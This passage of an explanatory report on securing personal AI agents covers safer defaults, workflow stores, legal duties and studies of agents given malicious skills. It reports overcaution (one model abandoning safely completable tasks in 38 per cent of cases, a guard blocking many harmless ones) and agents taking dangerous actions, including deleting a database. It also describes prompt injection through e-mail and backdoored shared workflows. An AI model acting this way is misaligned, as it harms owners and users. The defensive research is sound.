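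Restricting access avoids this problem but doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, describes how the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120. Six days before the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro under a licence that lets anyone use them. V4-Pro is weaker than Mythos Preview, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on AISI's tests. Restrictions therefore delay access to a given ability, and their value depends on how defenders use that time.

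Governments can impose restrictions too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and Fable 5, a related model that was already public. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says that this cut off all access to both models until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Meanwhile, honest customers lost a product for 18 days. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls may also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may draw money away from repairing the weak systems that attackers exploit.

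These measures do little about careless agents. The command that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, was an ordinary one that a provider has no reason to block.

### Safer defaults

Most people probably keep the settings they are given. Suppose a million people install a framework and one in ten changes its security settings. If the default is unsafe, at least 900,000 agents will be unsafe, compared with at most 100,000 if the default is safe. The framework's maker has to set the safe default only once, and the owners need no training.

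OpenClaw has made several changes of this kind since early 2026:

- In February, it blocked several high-risk tools from one of its web interfaces unless the owner allows them, according to *Security Hardening in v2026.2.13* (2026), a post signed by its creator, Peter Steinberger.
- Later that month, OpenClaw stopped sandboxes from sharing another container's network by default. To reverse this, the owner has to use a setting with "dangerously" in its name.
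- It has a command that checks an installation for common mistakes and repairs some of them, and its documentation includes a stricter configuration that owners can copy.
- It announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, to screen skills.
- The release notes of 30 June mention safer defaults for administrators.

The most important default has not become safer. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described letting the agent run any command without approval as "the chosen default" for trusted personal assistants. Owners must change that default to follow the advice on an earlier security page, which was to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gained confidence.

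OpenClaw defends this default by assuming that one trusted person controls each installation, and it advises people who don't trust each other to use separate ones. This is a reasonable way to decide who may give the agent orders, but an agent with one trusted owner may still read e-mail from strangers.

A later change had the opposite effect. OpenClaw's September *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 warn that agents sharing an installation can now read and search each other's conversations, including those with other users, unless somebody restricts them. The same version lets an administrator permit access to a single blocked image for a limited time, the kind of narrow permission that security requires. Owners therefore have to read the notes for each update, and the notes for this one cover more than 1,200 changes.

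Someone else can also supply the missing protections. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a ready-made policy. The agent can connect only to listed addresses and write to only two folders. The sandbox blocks any other connection and sends the owner an approval request. This reduces much of P to installing a different package, though NVIDIA is describing its own product. The owner still has to answer the requests, and one who approves nearly everything would soon undo the protection. The policy also can't stop an agent from misusing a mailbox that its owner has connected.

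### Vetted workflows instead of improvisation

Safer defaults limit what an improvising agent can damage. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026), Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose that agents should mostly stop improvising and instead choose from a shared store of tested programs, called workflows. An ordinary agent invents a plan within seconds and carries it out, whereas developers would normally spend weeks designing and testing software that moves money or deletes files.

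One example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an e-mail. An ordinary agent searches the inbox, where it may find the wrong Bob or a malicious message. Even a design like CaMeL relies on a script written in seconds and never tested. If Bob put the details in a linked document, the script may not have permission to open it.

An engineered workflow might work differently:

1. A model examines each incoming e-mail and decides whether it recommends somewhere to stay.
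2. If it does, the model extracts the place, the dates and the web address.
3. Ordinary software checks whether the address belongs to a trusted booking site.
4. If so, a booking button appears beside the message, and nothing happens until the user clicks it.

A prompt injection could make the button appear in the wrong place, but it couldn't forward the inbox. The model could still extract the wrong dates. Geambasu and colleagues don't claim this is the best design, and they worry that such buttons could clutter the screen. They argue that an agent working in seconds would never consider or test such a design.

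The store has three layers. The user's own agent receives a request and looks for a matching workflow in the shared repository. If there is none, a team of AI agents designs, attacks and tests a new one, which human experts can review before it enters the repository. The next person with a similar request can reuse that workflow.

Reuse makes this affordable because P, in the notation used for agents, becomes a shared cost. If a workflow costs $20,000 to build and people use it 200,000 times, the engineering costs ten cents per use. These figures are invented, and the calculation fails if requests are too varied. A workflow for one booking site is easy to test but serves few people. Broadening it to travel in general would serve many more, but would also add far more ways for it to go wrong.

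The proposal must also specify what the agent does when no workflow fits. The agent can make the user wait for one, which is safe but annoying, or it can improvise and have a workflow ready for next time, which leaves the first user unprotected. It can also chain several workflows, but testing each one separately doesn't show that the combination is safe.

Geambasu and colleagues present no experiments. Current coding agents need some human supervision, and automated testing finds only the attacks that the testing system can generate or look up. The store would also be shared, so an attacker who got a backdoor into a popular workflow could reach everyone who used it, which the researchers list among the threats. Their proposal is a plausible way to make P small for beginners, provided that somebody pays to maintain and defend the store.

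### How agents handle risky skills

Skills already let people share ready-made abilities, but without the testing that a workflow store would require. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when a skill is dangerous. They collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces and used a scanner, language models and human reviewers to select 263 risky ones. Of these, 139 were malicious under any circumstances, and the other 124 could be safe with the user's clear permission but dangerous without it.

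The researchers paired each skill with a harmless request and ran it in a sandbox with invented passwords, files and online services. Every task could be completed safely. The agent had been told to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks. Another AI agent then judged from the records whether the tested agent had taken the dangerous action and whether it had warned the user.

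Across 15 combinations of model and harness, agents took the dangerous action in 17 to 53 per cent of cases. The safest combination was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the least safe was Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. On average, agents took the dangerous action in 22.0 per cent of cases with the openly malicious skills and 35.6 per cent with those that depended on permission. They did worst with skills that hijacked the agent's own instructions or expanded its powers, acting dangerously about half the time.

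Recognising a danger didn't always stop an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned of the risk in 73 per cent of cases but still took the dangerous action in 27 per cent. Agents could also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned the user's task in 38 per cent of cases, even though there was a safe way to finish it. The test used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a guard skill, a set of instructions for spotting risky skills. They either made it available for the agent to consult or loaded it every time.

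| Model | Dangerous actions without guard | Guard available | Guard always loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 43.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 29.7% | 14.4% |

Leaving the guard available helped little, because an agent has to detect a possible problem before consulting it. Loading the guard every time roughly halved the average rate. These results probably overstate the guard's effectiveness, since the researchers based it on the same risk categories they used to build the test.

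In a separate test with 40 safe skills, the guard blocked tasks unnecessarily 1.9 per cent of the time when it was merely available and 22.5 per cent when it was always loaded. If an owner's agent used skills 1,000 times and 50 of those uses involved a risky skill, always loading the guard would prevent about eight dangerous actions and block about 214 harmless tasks, at the average rates in these tests. The guard is easy to install, but many owners would switch it off because it blocks so many harmless tasks.

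### Generating and repairing skills

A marketplace could instead repair skills before anyone installs them. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027), in *TRUSS*, a paper for a software engineering conference in July 2027, describe a system that writes skills and tests them in a loop:

1. A generator writes the skill from source material, with or without a description of the task.
2. A checker reads the whole package and compares it with nine safety rules, such as staying within authorised data and running only trusted code.
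3. If the skill passes, a test agent uses it in a disposable sandbox. Software between the agent and its tools blocks forbidden actions and records every attempt.
4. A refiner uses the recorded failures to revise the skill, which goes back to step 2 and has to pass every check again.

Step 3 catches problems that are hard to see in the text. A skill may download a file in one step and run it several steps later, and each step can look reasonable on its own.

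The researchers first tested detection on 84 pairs of skills, each with a clean version and one containing a planted attack. A language model that only read the skills found 19 per cent of the attacks. The checks in step 2 found 94 per cent, but almost a fifth of their warnings were false. The full system found every attack and raised no false alarms. This is an excellent benchmark result, but real attackers can design skills to behave well during testing.

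The results of the repair test are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues ran 155 cases in which a skill might lead an agent to do something harmful, each before and after repair.

| Result | Agent with GPT-5.5 | Agent with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded before repair | 38.7% | 46.5% |
| Attack succeeded after repair | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Agent completed the task safely after repair | 52.9% | 23.9% |

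Repair never made a safe case unsafe. But with GPT-5.5, half of the attacks that had worked before repair still worked after it, and only slightly more than half of all tasks were both completed and safe.

TRUSS did better when it wrote new skills. On 187 tasks, the agent succeeded 17 per cent of the time without a skill, 30 per cent with the generator's first draft and 53 per cent with the finished skill. The share of safe runs rose from 51 to 75 and then to 100 per cent. However, the safety score came from the system's own records of controlled runs, so it shows only that the skills passed this kind of test. The paper also doesn't show how much each step contributed.

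A guard skill is only advice, like the hints that barely helped in SusVibes. Many attacks also still work after automated repair, so a beginner still has to limit what the agent can reach.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could make somebody pay for those limits. In the European Union and California, the most specific duties apply to large companies, while an individual who deploys an agent mostly faces older, general laws.

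The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for deployers. The owner of the ceramics shop uses her agent for business, so she isn't exempt, but the Act doesn't treat answering customers' questions as a high-risk use. Her clearest duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a business to protect its customers' data in proportion to the risk. She may well breach this duty if she gives an unprotected agent access to her whole mailbox.

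The main EU law for a framework's maker is the Cyber Resilience Act. Kemper (2025) explains in *When the Vibes Are Off* that the Act requires makers of software products to build in security from the start, assess the risks, and generally provide security updates for at least five years. Under the Act as passed, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The Act covers software supplied commercially and largely exempts open-source projects that nobody makes money from. A volunteer project could therefore have very few duties, while a company that sells a product based on the same code has the full set.

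Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 similarly targets the largest developers, who have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law places no duties on someone who runs an agent at home or on a small framework. Those people can still face a negligence claim if their carelessness harms somebody, and businesses that hold Californians' personal information have to protect it with reasonable security. Another state law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, although the injured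 person still has to prove the rest of the case.

Liability mostly applies after the damage is done, and it can deter people only if they know about the risk beforehand. Kemper adds that software companies often limit their liability by contract and that customers can't easily judge whether software is secure. A vibe coder could also ask an agent to write the risk assessment and technical documents that regulators want. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance", because the documents can look right even if nobody has done the work they describe. She proposes reviewing the code manually, but a beginner lacks the skill to do that.

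### Restrict amateurs or make security easy

One response to inexperienced developers is to keep powerful agents away from people who can't secure them, for example by requiring a licence or limiting which models they can use. The other is to let them build agents but make the secure way the easiest, through isolation, narrow permissions and tested workflows.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, but their case for resilience is the most developed argument for the second approach. They use resilience to mean society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. They describe him as arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers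 don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary limits on what companies may release.

They reply that such limits depend on a single barrier. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. If a leak, a cheaper way to train models or a foreign release breaks the barrier, a society that relied on it has no other defense. To maintain it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then perhaps research, and the demands would grow with each new model.

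Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence also involves amateurs. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The response was to improve browsers, operating systems and the way companies repaired flaws, and to pay people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws, far faster than people can, have been freely available for years, and defenders made them part of their routine. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar investment for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and checks on orders of synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks.

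The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is that it takes time to build. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace its old systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, writing that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, that the early internet went through a painful period, and that the American government is bad at the coordinated work resilience requires. Resilience also has to succeed in many places at once. If 10,000 weakly protected organisations need to improve and 95 per cent of them do, an attacker still has 500 to choose from. That is a large improvement for ordinary crime, but it may not be enough if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

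A delay of a few months is then worth having if defenders get the stronger model first and use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The remaining disputes are whether restrictions should outlast that head start and whether governments would do the slow work if a barrier made it seem less urgent.

Careless agents are another weak point for *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. That describes a hospital buying equipment fairly well, but an OpenClaw owner can give an agent access to their inbox, passwords and command line on the first evening, without the gradual adoption that is supposed to filter out unreliable systems.

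This still doesn't make restricting amateurs a better policy than secure defaults. A licensing requirement would be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-source framework and an open-weight model at home, and it would miss professionals such as Crane and Yue, whose agents also went wrong. Secure defaults apply to both groups, and nobody has to decide who counts as an amateur. But owners can switch the defaults off, and every extra restriction gives them a reason to.

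Narrower rules could apply at the point where agents put other people at risk. A hosting company could stop agents from deleting customers' data immediately, as Railway now does, and a payment service could give agents only accounts with low limits. Narayanan and Kapoor are most wary of restrictions that anticipate unproven harm and burden people who didn't cause it. The hosting and payment rules respond to accidents that have already happened, and they leave people free to experiment with their own files. They make services somewhat slower and less convenient for honest users, and each company has to build them, but they work whichever model the agent runs on and whoever set it up.
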